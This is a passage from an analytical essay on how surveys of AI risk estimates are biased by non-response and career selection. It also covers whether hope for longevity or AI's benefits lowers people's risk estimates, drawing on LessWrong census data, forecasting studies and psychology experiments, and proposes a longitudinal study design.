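Neither question was about extinction. One respondent pointed out that the destruction of the world would count, but so would a wonderful future that could have been far better. This person gave a compromise figure and would have given a lower one for destruction alone. Another answered 50% to the question about unintended behaviour, but said the answer was more like 15% on a narrower reading. Readers who later quoted the survey as showing a 30% chance of doom left out this uncertainty about which outcomes the 30% covered.

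The comments also make respondents as a group seem more pessimistic than their estimates do, because people who gave high probabilities were more likely to explain their answers.

Most of the people who received the survey didn't answer it. This can cause non-response bias, an error that arises when people who answer differ in their views from people who don't. If R is the share who reply, then

average of everyone = R × average of those who reply + (1 − R) × average of those who don't.

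Here R is 44/117, or about 38%. On the question about unintended behaviour, those who replied averaged about 40%. If those who didn't reply would have averaged 10%, the average for everyone would be about 21%. If they would have averaged 60%, it would be about 52%. R is itself approximate, because somebody at OpenAI posted the survey in a channel with 85 members and had to guess how many qualified.

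Bensinger worried that MIRI staff, who were among the most pessimistic people in the field, might have been more willing than others to answer a colleague. In a rough check, he found that they were 15% of the people he contacted and 19% of the respondents who named an employer. That difference isn't large, but the check is weak because 17 of the 44 respondents named no employer. He also suspected that some people might have leaned towards his own well-known views in their answers.

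The survey was still useful because it showed that the man who ran it had overestimated how worried safety researchers were. He had written that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a great loss of value from unsolved safety problems. Among respondents from those organisations who did safety or strategy research, only 11 of 19 (58%) did so. He had spent years among these people, so his mistake is a good reason to ask people for numbers instead of relying on a camp's reputation.

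A newer survey reached more senior people. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Nine people said 70% or more.

This question didn't mention AI as the cause. One respondent thought extinction would be hard to bring about and attributed most of their estimate to indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about what counted as "disempowerment". One said it wouldn't include a future in which people deliberately handed control to successors that kept many human values. Another put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely,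 though they added that it might not be bad. The distinction between worthy heirs and usurpers, which separates some accelerationists from everyone else, therefore also affects safety leaders' estimates.

### How a job can select for worry

One critic of the 2026 results complained that the organisers had invited people who largely agreed with one another, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then reported that leaders in the field agreed. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos, and that the answers varied widely. Both points seem fair, but a more basic kind of selection happens years before the organisers send invitations.

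Few people give up another career to prevent something they think has a 1% chance of happening. Suppose that among people who know enough to work on AI risk, 70% put the risk at 2%, 20% put it at 10% and 10% put it at 50%. The median is 2% and the mean is 8.4%. Now suppose that the chance of taking a job in AI safety is proportional to a person's estimate, so that someone at 50% is 25 times as likely to take one as someone at 2%. The people in those jobs will be distributed like this:

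| Risk estimate | Share of all who could do the work | Share of those who take the job |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 17% |
| 10% | 20% | 24% |
| 50% | 10% | 60% |

The median among those who take the jobs is 50%, and the mean is 32%. In general, if the original group has mean μ and variance σ², the mean among those who take the job is

μ + σ²/μ,

so selection raises the average most where people disagree most. Estimates of AI risk differ enormously, which makes this an unusually strong effect here. Selection by timing works in the same way. People who think that human-level AI is a century away have less reason to spend their careers on it now, so a meeting of safety leaders will probably also expect AI to arrive sooner than other experts do.

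The leaders' estimates may still be right, even if people who already worry about AI are more likely to work on safety. Safety researchers have spent more time on the question than almost anyone else, and some may have become more worried because of what they learned. But this selection means their average can't be treated as the view of everyone who has studied the question. Researchers could find out how much of the difference comes from selection by asking people for their estimates when they first apply for safety jobs and again five years later.

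### Does knowing more make people worry?

Researchers sometimes try to address this problem by asking how much respondents know. In 2025, Severin Field published a survey of 111 AI experts in which the least concerned were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. Field suggested that communication about AI safety should begin by explaining such concepts.

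That advice makes most sense if learning about the ideas makes people more concerned. But people may have been worried before they learned about the ideas, as may be true of LessWrong's more involved members. In that case, a lecture on instrumental convergence would teach the experts the terms without changing how concerned they are.

The complacency hypothesis suggests a third possibility, that people who hope for a great deal from AI avoid reading about its dangers. Their hope could then cause both their unfamiliarity and their lack of concern. Yudkowsky said he had overlooked the danger when he was young, which would fit this pattern. The survey can't distinguish such people from experts who were busy or who read a little, found it unconvincing and stopped.

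Field's other results show that experts can be concerned about AI risk without knowing the term "instrumental convergence". Of the 111 experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of the term, so at least 57% agreed without having heard of it. Knowing the term may partly reflect whether someone spends time among people who use it. An engineer could understand that a machine with a task to finish has a reason to avoid being switched off without ever having heard the phrase.

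Experiments give mixed support to the idea that learning about AI risk makes people worry more. Newcomers at Soares's Harvard talk became more concerned, but the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project barely changed their views after spending 80 hours on the arguments. The obvious next step would be to teach the concepts to a randomly chosen half of a group of experts and compare the two halves some months later.

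### Researchers who were not asked about doom in advance

AI Impacts runs the largest survey of AI researchers. It invites people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals, whether or not they are interested in safety. The autumn 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those invited. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

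Here are the main results side by side.

| Survey | People who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk workers, 2021 | 44 | A drastically worse future because AI doesn't do what its deployers intend | 30% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2,778 in the whole survey | Extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI, such as extinction | 5% |
| LessWrong census, 2024 | 236 | A catastrophe of any kind that kills over 90% of people by 2100 | 30% |
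| Safety leaders, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

Safety leaders may consider AI five times as dangerous as ordinary AI researchers do, but their survey answers don't establish this. The two groups answered different questions more than two years apart, and AI improved a great deal in that time. The leaders' question also included causes other than AI, which should raise their estimates.

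Only 15% of the invited researchers replied, so non-response could matter a lot. Half of the respondents gave 5% or more, which on its own shows only that at least 7.5% of those invited would give such an answer. Any stronger conclusion depends on whether the people who replied resemble those who didn't, and AI Impacts has three kinds of evidence that they do.

The invitation didn't tell researchers that the survey would ask about human extinction, so their views on the subject gave them no special reason to accept or decline. This is a large advantage over Bensinger's survey, whose recipients knew what they were replying to. However, some researchers would have recognised the survey's name, because earlier rounds had attracted a lot of press coverage.

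Few people dropped out once they had started. If the questions about extinction had driven away sceptics, there should have been many dropouts when those questions appeared. Sceptics who stayed might have answered carelessly, but the data at least include their answers.

The most informative check compares respondents by how much thought they had given to the subject. If worried people were especially keen to take part, respondents with little interest should be the best guide to those who didn't. Their median was also 5%. That is reassuring, though this relies on people who never reply being similar to people who reply without much interest.

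A matching median is also a coarse test, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If five people answer 1%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 10%, and another five answer 5%, 5%, 5%, 50% and 90%, both groups have a median of 5%, but their means are 5.2% and 31%. To rule out differences like this, one would want to compare the whole spread of answers, not just the median.

Together, these checks make it unlikely that the 5% figure comes mainly from worried researchers being more likely to reply. But they can't correct for who becomes an AI researcher. Someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone may prefer not to help build it, so selection by occupation should make AI researchers less worried than other people who know as much, just as it makes safety researchers more worried. Even a 100% response rate wouldn't fix this, because people who left the field or never entered it weren't invited. The 5%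 and the 25% may both be unrepresentative, in opposite directions.

A newer round of the survey exists, at least in part. AlexChalk (2025) asked for more recent evidence in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon". In 2026, people discussing the safety leaders' answers were still comparing them with the 2023 figures. Those figures predate most of the progress that now worries people, so they are a poor guide to what AI researchers think at the end of 2026.

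### One date and one set of people

A survey can show how widely its respondents' views differed on a particular date, which is often more informative than the median. The safety leaders did not all expect doom. Their estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment ranged from 5% to 95%, and a quarter of them put it at 14% or less. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest for superforecasters and specialists, the middle 90% of estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, even after leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero.

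Turnover among a survey's respondents can look like a change of mind. This may have happened with politics in the survey of effective altruists, which had about 40% fewer respondents in 2024 than in 2022. The share on the centre-left appeared to have grown, but one reader calculated that their number had fallen by about 300. This reader suspected that left-wing members had quit the movement after its scandals, and doubted that many had changed their politics. Someone replied that the survey's organisers could partly check this by matching answers across years for people who log in or give an email address.

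The LessWrong census has a similar device, an optional key that lets the organiser recognise returning respondents. The key could be used to check whether people who took the census in both 2023 and 2024 raised or lowered their estimates, although the catastrophe question changed, so answers to it can't be compared reliably. The key also can't reveal a change of mind in people who stop worrying about AI and then leave, because their last answers will date from when they were still worried.

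Motives are even harder to infer. A person might answer 5% because they long for a cure for ageing and don't want to think about what could go wrong, because they distrust long theoretical arguments, or because they expect today's methods to reach a dead end. The recorded answer would be 5% in each case. Organisers can ask respondents for their reasons, but the answers would be open to the same doubts as conversion narratives.

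Accelerationists, the other side of the quarrel, are almost absent from these surveys. None was designed to reach them, and they have no membership list to sample from. An invitation posted on Twitter would bring in whoever happened to be following the right accounts that week. People who have left either camp would be even harder to find. A researcher could email everyone who gave an address in an old LessWrong census and hasn't taken one since, but former members who no longer care about AI would be the least likely to reply.

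## Direct tests of whether hope lowers risk estimates

Testing the complacency hypothesis directly requires measuring both how much each person wants what AI might bring and how likely they think a catastrophe is. Nobody appears to have published both measures for a large group of transhumanists. The closest substitutes are LessWrong users' views on avoiding death, predictions of when AI will arrive, and experiments about card games, football and climate change.

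### Cryonics on LessWrong

Cryonics is the practice of freezing people soon after death in the hope that future technology will revive them. Signing up takes money and effort, so it is better evidence than a survey answer that someone wants to live longer. Respondents to the LessWrong census also estimate the probability that an average person frozen today will be revived. If wanting something makes it seem more likely, the people who most want revival should give the highest estimates.

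The 2013 census seemed to show the opposite. Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, compared newcomers with experienced members. The newcomers had been in the community for less than six months and had no karma, the points readers give for good posts and comments. The experienced members had been there for more than two years and had over 1,000 points.

| | Newcomers | Experienced members |
|---|---|---|
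| Number of people | 93 | 134 |
| Average time in the community | 1.3 months | 4.5 years |
| Average chance given to revival | 21% | 15% |
| Had signed up | 0% | 13% |
| Rejected the idea of signing up | 48% | 25% |

The gap between the estimates was only marginally significant, but the 2012 census had found a gap in the same direction (15% against 12%). Yvain concluded that experienced members were less inclined to believe in cryonics but more willing to act on a small chance of a very large benefit. If so, they wanted revival more than the newcomers did, and this desire had not inflated their estimates.

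Mitchell Porter, another LessWrong member, pointed out that the averages combined two kinds of people. A reader had used the public data to sort the experienced members by whether they had signed up.

| Experienced members who | Number | Average chance given to revival |
|---|---|---|
| Did not want to sign up | 32 | 0.8% |
| Were still considering it | 44 | 7.0% |
| Wanted to but had not | 29 | 32.1% |
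| Had signed up | 18 | 26.6% |

Those who had signed up averaged 26.6%, and the other 105 averaged 12.1%. The experienced members had a low average because most of them doubted cryonics, and a high sign-up rate because a few believed in it. The averages alone had made it look as though the same people doubted cryonics and signed up for it, which is another example of the ecological fallacy, on a small scale.

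Porter's point removes some evidence against wishful thinking but doesn't provide any for it. People who think cryonics might work have a good reason to sign up, so their estimates could explain their commitment. The highest estimates came from people who wanted to sign up but hadn't. One reader wondered whether they were exaggerating the odds to get themselves to do it.

Part of Yvain's argument still holds. Some newcomers must have put the chance of revival at 21% or more, and none of them had signed up for cryonics. But they had been in the community for only 1.3 months on average, which is little time to make the arrangements. Experienced members might also hate death more, as a participant in the discussion noted, and the census did not ask about that.

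Gwern Branwen, in *LessWrong and cryonics*, tried to settle the matter by pooling 3,920 responses from the censuses of 2009 to 2014, leaving out people known to have answered before. Branwen ranked everyone's attitude to signing up, from flat refusal to a completed contract. Among the 64% who had answered all the relevant questions, the correlations were:

- willingness to sign up and the estimated chance of revival: 0.27
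- karma and the estimated chance of revival: −0.04
- karma and willingness to sign up: 0.06

Branwen wanted to know whether karma was linked to willingness only through the estimate, or also directly. The page includes code for comparing these two models but doesn't report the result, though the correlations give a rough answer. The overall correlation between karma and willingness is 0.06. The link through the estimate contributes −0.04 × 0.27, or about −0.01, so the direct link must be about 0.07. This means that among people with the same estimate, those with more karma were slightly more willing to sign up, as Yvain had supposed. But this explains only about half of 1% of the differences in willingness, and karma is so unevenly spread (half the respondents had none and one had 15,000 points) that simple correlations describe it badly.

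Later data support Porter's conclusion. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* reports that people who had signed up for cryonics or were considering it gave revival a better chance than others did. It presents this result as contradicting the earlier finding, but the result contradicts only what the group averages seemed to show.

The same census provides better evidence that people can want something badly without convincing themselves that it will happen. The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) reports that 48 people had signed up for cryonics or were finishing the paperwork, but only 14 of them answered "yes" when asked whether it will work as currently practised. The other 34 had committed to the procedure but did not say it would work. They resemble someone who favours building AI quickly while admitting that it might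 go wrong.

### Wanting long life and expecting it

The complacency hypothesis is about how likely people think a catastrophe is, whereas cryonics estimates concern a good outcome. The LessWrong census also includes a question on how likely someone alive today is to live to 1,000, and each respondent's answer can be compared with their answer about a global catastrophe.

The longevity question measures what people expect, not what they want. In an early version, people estimated the probability that at least one living person would reach the age of 1,000. By 2016, the estimate was conditional on no catastrophe destroying civilisation in that time. Let s be the chance that civilisation survives, and c the chance that someone reaches 1,000 if it does. The answer to the early version should be s × c, because nobody will live that long if civilisation collapses. For the same c, people who are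 calmer about catastrophe would give higher answers, so hopeful people would look calm even if hope had no effect on anyone.

Suppose two people agree that c is 30%, but one thinks civilisation has a 90% chance of surviving and the other thinks it has a 40% chance. The first should answer 27% and the second 12%. The calmer person then seems to expect more from medicine, even though they both expect the same from it.

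The size of this effect depends on how widely opinions vary. If s and c are unrelated, the correlation between s × c and s is

(average of c × standard deviation of s) / standard deviation of (s × c).

In 2016, the average answer to the conditional longevity question was 25.3%, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points. The average chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe was 76.3%, with a standard deviation of 22.9 points. With these figures, the formula gives

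(0.253 × 0.229) / 0.250 ≈ 0.23.

So arithmetic alone would have given the unconditional question a correlation of about −0.23 with the risk of catastrophe. The correlation would be stronger if people also considered dangers after 2100.

Real respondents may not calculate so carefully. In *2011 Survey Results*, the average estimate was 23.6% for the longevity question and 67.6% for the chance of reaching 2100 safely. Adding the condition should have raised the longevity figure to about 35% (23.6 / 0.676), but in 2016 it was only 25.3%. The respondents had changed too, but many may have ignored the condition.

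Nobody appears to have published a correlation between these longevity answers and estimates of AI risk. The closest result is from the 2013 census, where answers to the questions about longevity and global catastrophe had a correlation of −0.11 among 1,513 people. The people who analysed that census concluded that believers in long life were slightly less likely to believe in a catastrophe, as the complacency hypothesis predicts.

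Respondents probably read the question backwards, relying on its misleading label rather than its description. The average answer in 2013 was 73%, which fits between 71% in 2012 and 76% in 2016, when the organisers reported the answers as the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. If so, people who thought long life was more likely thought humanity was slightly less likely to avoid a catastrophe, which is the opposite of what the complacency hypothesis predicts.

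One result seems to support the other reading. People who were surer that humans are warming the planet also gave higher answers to the catastrophe question, which would make more sense if higher answers meant more danger. But some respondents write 0.8 when they mean 80%, which would put their answers to both questions close to zero. If about 2% of people did this, it would produce the whole correlation between the two answers. Neither this mistake nor the unconditional wording of the longevity question can explain the correlation of −0.11, because both would raise it.

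The correlation of −0.11 is still weak evidence against the hypothesis. It accounts for only about 1% of the differences between people, and it covers every kind of catastrophe. Only 14% of respondents chose unfriendly AI as the most likely one. Both answers may also depend on how powerful people expect AI to become, since someone who expects superintelligence soon has more reason to expect both very long lives and disaster. A critic of the question's early wording argued that within 1,000 years there will almost certainly be either a catastrophe or a friendly superintelligence, and wanted the question to rule out strong AI as well.

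The census medians fit that explanation. Between 2016 and 2023, as AI advanced greatly, the median answer about longevity rose from 10% to 20%, while the median estimate of the chance of avoiding a catastrophe fell from 80% to 65%. But different people answered in the two years, so this does not show that anyone became both more hopeful and more afraid.

Attitudes to cryonics are a closer measure of desire. In 2016, about 34% of those who answered had signed up or said they would like to, and 28% did not want to. An analyst could compare how likely the two groups thought catastrophe was, but even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone in ten years has little reason to pay for cryonics.

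A first attempt could use the Astral Codex Ten surveys. Alexander has released the answers of about 5,500 of the 5,981 people counted in *ACX Survey Results 2024* (2024), and of a similar number from *ACX Survey Results 2025*. Neither report gives a correlation between hope for a long life and estimates of AI risk. If a future survey asked how much people want a long life and how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, 5,500 responses would usually be enough to detect a correlation as small as 0.04.

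### Technology that arrives just in time

Hope could also affect the date people predict for a technology. In 2007, the technology writer Kevin Kelly described what he called the Maes–Garreau law, according to which people expect a technology they hope for to arrive just before they would die without it. He named it after Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the pattern independently. Some of Maes's colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. She compared the dates they predicted for this with the years in which they would turn 70, and the two matched suspiciously well.

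Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), using 95 past predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. They compared each predicted date with an estimate of when the forecaster would die. If the law held, the two dates would often be close, but only 12 of the 95 predictions (13%) were within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

That is no more than we would expect by chance. If the predicted dates for AI were spread evenly from 30 years before the forecaster's death to 30 years after it, a ten-year window would contain 17% of them. Armstrong and Sotala instead found that more than a third of the forecasters, whatever their age, expected AI in 15 to 25 years.

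A habit like that can produce what looks like a Maes–Garreau law. A 60-year-old who expects to live to 80 and predicts AI in 20 years seems to have chosen the year they expect to die, while a 30-year-old with the same life expectancy and prediction would have 30 years left when AI arrived. Maes may have noticed the pattern because of how old her colleagues were. A better test is whether older forecasters predict earlier dates than younger ones do, as they should if they are trying to fit AI into the time they have left.

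The 2012 result counts against the strict form of the law, but hope might still bring predictions forward without making them cluster near the forecasters' expected deaths. A person who wants to be saved has no reason to prefer rescue at the last minute. The law also does not apply to some of the forecasters, who had shown no wish for AI to save them. People who expect AI in 200 years seldom publish a date, which makes published predictions look more hopeful than general opinion.

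The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey* reports that older respondents to the 2014 LessWrong census gave lower chances of revival through cryonics, with a correlation of −0.16. Respondents above the median age of 26 gave an average of 18%, compared with 27% for those below it. If people grew more hopeful out of desperation as death approached, we would expect the opposite. However, most of these respondents were too young to be desperate, and older and younger members differ in many other ways.

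Even if the Maes–Garreau effect were proven, it would only describe when people expect superintelligence to arrive, not how dangerous they think it will be. A person may predict an earlier date for superintelligence and still think it will probably kill them.

### Does wanting something make it seem likelier?

Experiments have an advantage over all this evidence because researchers can randomly assign which outcome each participant wants. Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed such experiments in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007). In a typical study, participants know what share of the cards in a deck are marked and predict whether the next card will be marked. Some win money if it is, while others lose money.

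People predict a marked card more often when drawing one would win them money. But Krizan and Windschitl found little evidence that the money changes the probability they give for drawing one. The difference makes sense because a prediction forces a choice. If half the cards are marked, both guesses are equally good, so people may as well predict the card they want. When asked for a probability, they can say 50%.

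Windschitl, Krizan and two colleagues found further support for this account in later experiments, published as *The Desirability Bias in Predictions* (2010). Desire mostly influenced people's guesses where the evidence left room for guessing, and had much less effect on how they weighed the evidence. If the same is true of AI, hope might influence whether someone says "it will be fine" or "it will kill us" when pressed to choose, but have little effect on a stated risk estimate.

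Outside the laboratory, desire seems to have more influence. For *Hope Over Experience* (2011), Cade Massey, Joseph Simmons and David Armor asked American football fans to predict games every week for a season. The fans were too optimistic about their favourite teams, even though they could earn money for accuracy and soon saw the results. They were as biased after four months as after four weeks. People who forecast an AI catastrophe don't get weekly results to check their predictions against.

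A study of the 2016 American presidential election came closer to separating hope from expectation. Ben Tappin, Leslie van der Leer and Ryan McKay asked 900 people whom they wanted to win and whom they expected to win, then showed them polling evidence for one of the candidates. *The Heart Trumps the Head* (2017) reports that people changed their expectations more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it agreed with what they already believed. Many people wanted one candidate and expected the other, so the researchers could distinguish wishful thinking from a general reluctance to change one's mind.

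Maya Bar-Hillel, David Budescu and Moty Amar promised people money if a particular football team won its next World Cup match. *Predicting World Cup Results* (2008) reports that these people rated the team's chances higher than others who would be paid if its opponent won. But the estimates rose by about as much when the researchers offered no money and only said the team was of special interest. Attention alone may therefore have produced what looked like wishful thinking. For the same reason, people who spend years imagining either abundance or extinction may find the outcome they imagine easier to believe in.

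A very bad outcome can also seem more likely because it is bad. In *Estimating the Probability of Negative Events* (2009), Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn showed people the same display of an event's objective probability but varied how bad the event would be. People judged a controllable event more likely when its consequences were extremely bad. Harris and colleagues suggest that people lean towards overestimating the risk of a disaster because underestimating it usually does more harm. A risk advocate's estimate could be too high for this reason, even if hope played no part in it.

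The football fan in these experiments wants a team to win and estimates the chance that it will. But almost everyone wants AI not to kill them, including people who warn about the risk, so a simple tendency to believe what one wants should lower everyone's risk estimate. The complacency hypothesis requires that wanting AI's benefits also lowers the estimate further.

The most relevant experiment is therefore about technology. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Melissa Finucane, Ali Alhakami, Paul Slovic and Stephen Johnson gave people information about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. People who read that a technology had large benefits tended to judge its risks lower, although they had read nothing new about its risks. Reading that the risks were low also made the benefits seem greater. Finucane and colleagues argue that people base both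 judgements on an overall good or bad feeling about a technology. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated the experiment with many more participants and again found that the two judgements moved in opposite directions.

This experiment is the best experimental support for the complacency hypothesis, because information about benefits alone changed people's judgements of danger. But it differs greatly from the transhumanist dispute. Participants rated risks on a scale rather than estimating the probability of a catastrophe, and most had probably never studied the technologies closely. Yudkowsky and More have each argued about AI for decades and don't need to rely on a general feeling. The experiment also changed how beneficial people thought a technology was, not how much they wanted those benefits. And since the effect works in both directions, an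 accelerationist's hope could equally result from their calm about the risks.

### Hopeful messages about the climate

Complacency can also mean doing less about a danger, however large people think it is. In experiments reported in Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding's *A Cautionary Note About Messages of Hope* (2016), people read either an encouraging account of the world's progress in limiting carbon emissions or a gloomier one. Those who read the encouraging account saw climate change as less of a risk and felt less distressed about it, which made them less motivated to reduce emissions. They also felt more hopeful, but hope had little connection with motivation, while distress had a strong one.

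The encouraging account gave readers evidence as well as hope, so we can't conclude that hope made them complacent. If emissions are under better control, climate change is less dangerous, and a reader who learns this has good reason to lower their estimate. A test of the complacency hypothesis would have to increase people's hope without giving them a reason to think the danger is smaller.

Related studies suggest that the reason for hope matters more than the amount. In *Hope and Climate Change* (2012), Maria Ojala surveyed young Swedes and separated hope that rested on playing down the problem from hope that rested on trust in people's ability to solve it. Those with the first kind tended to do less for the environment, while those with the second kind tended to do more. Because this was a survey, acting may have made people hopeful rather than the other way around. In *Is Hope Good for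 Motivating Collective Action in the Context of Climate Change?* (2019), Martijn van Zomeren, Inga Pauls and Smadar Cohen-Chen raised people's hope in experiments, but this did not make them more motivated to act. Hope seemed mainly to help them cope with their feelings.

Gloom doesn't reliably motivate people either. In a study published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues compared short climate messages among about 59,000 people in 63 countries. A frightening message did the most to get people to share information on social media, but it also made them do less of a tedious task that paid for planting trees.

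Ojala's distinction is probably the most useful result for AI. Someone may be hopeful because they think researchers will solve the safety problem if they work hard enough, or because they think there is no problem. Both people would get the same score on a survey that asks only "How hopeful are you about AI?" The findings about motivation are less useful. A person might do nothing about AI because they think it is safe, or because they think it will kill everyone whatever they do. Most people also have fewer obvious ways to make superintelligence safer than to reduce their own emissions.

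### A study that would settle more

A better study would start before people join either camp. Researchers could recruit people who are beginning their first course on AI, or who have just opened an account on a forum where people discuss it, and follow them for five or ten years. At the start, each person would answer several separate questions:

- How much would they give up for a treatment, developed without AI, that offered 500 more healthy years?
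- If there is no catastrophe, how likely is AI to provide such a treatment in their lifetime?
- How likely is AI to cause human extinction by 2100, and how likely are a pandemic and a nuclear war to do so?
- What is the highest risk of extinction from AI that they would accept in return for its benefits?

The first question measures desire independently of opinions about AI. The second measures expectation, and its condition prevents a purely arithmetical link between that answer and the risk estimate. The estimates for other disasters, together with a short personality test, would help researchers account for temperament. The last question would show who is knowingly accepting a risk.

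The researchers would then show everyone real evidence about AI, such as the results of new safety tests, and ask for their estimates again. A random half would see a worrying result first, and the rest would see a reassuring one first. Suppose everyone starts at 20%, and the worrying result should double the odds of catastrophe while the reassuring one should halve them. Different kinds of people would respond differently.

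| How the person responds | After the worrying result | After the reassuring result |
|---|---|---|
| Gives both results their proper weight | 33% | 11% |
| Distrusts all new evidence | 26% | 15% |
| Accepts good news and resists bad news | 26% | 11% |

Only the last person is thinking wishfully. If a study presented only bad news, researchers could not distinguish this person from the one who distrusts all evidence. If the people who initially most wanted long life were also the most likely to respond this way, that would support the complacency hypothesis far more strongly than any existing correlation. The desire for long life would still not be randomly assigned, so the researchers would also need to change it in some participants, perhaps with good news from research such as Wood's mouse experiments.

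Repeated surveys could show whether people's hopes or their risk estimates change first. If people with high hopes and average risk estimates later lower their estimates, hope may be responsible. If their estimates fall first and their hopes rise afterwards, they are probably looking forward to AI because they have come to think it is safe.

The researchers would have to keep surveying people after they leave an accelerationist group. Suppose 100 hopeful people join one, and 30 of them quit because worrying evidence persuades them. A survey of the 70 who stayed would suggest that hopeful people ignore bad news, although 30 of the original 100 had acted on it. Paying people to answer and emailing them directly, instead of reaching them through the group, would reduce this problem.

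To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 between initial hope and later changes in risk estimates, researchers would need about 780 people to complete the study. If half of the participants dropped out, they would have to recruit about 1,560, a modest number compared with the thousands who take Alexander's surveys. The organiser of LessWrong's census could start with little effort by adding a question about desire and using the census's optional key to follow newcomers over time.

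Even this study would show little about the people who lead the two camps. If one in 50 recruits went on to argue publicly for slowing AI or for speeding it up, the 780 still in the study would include about 16 such people, too few to compare the camps with any confidence.
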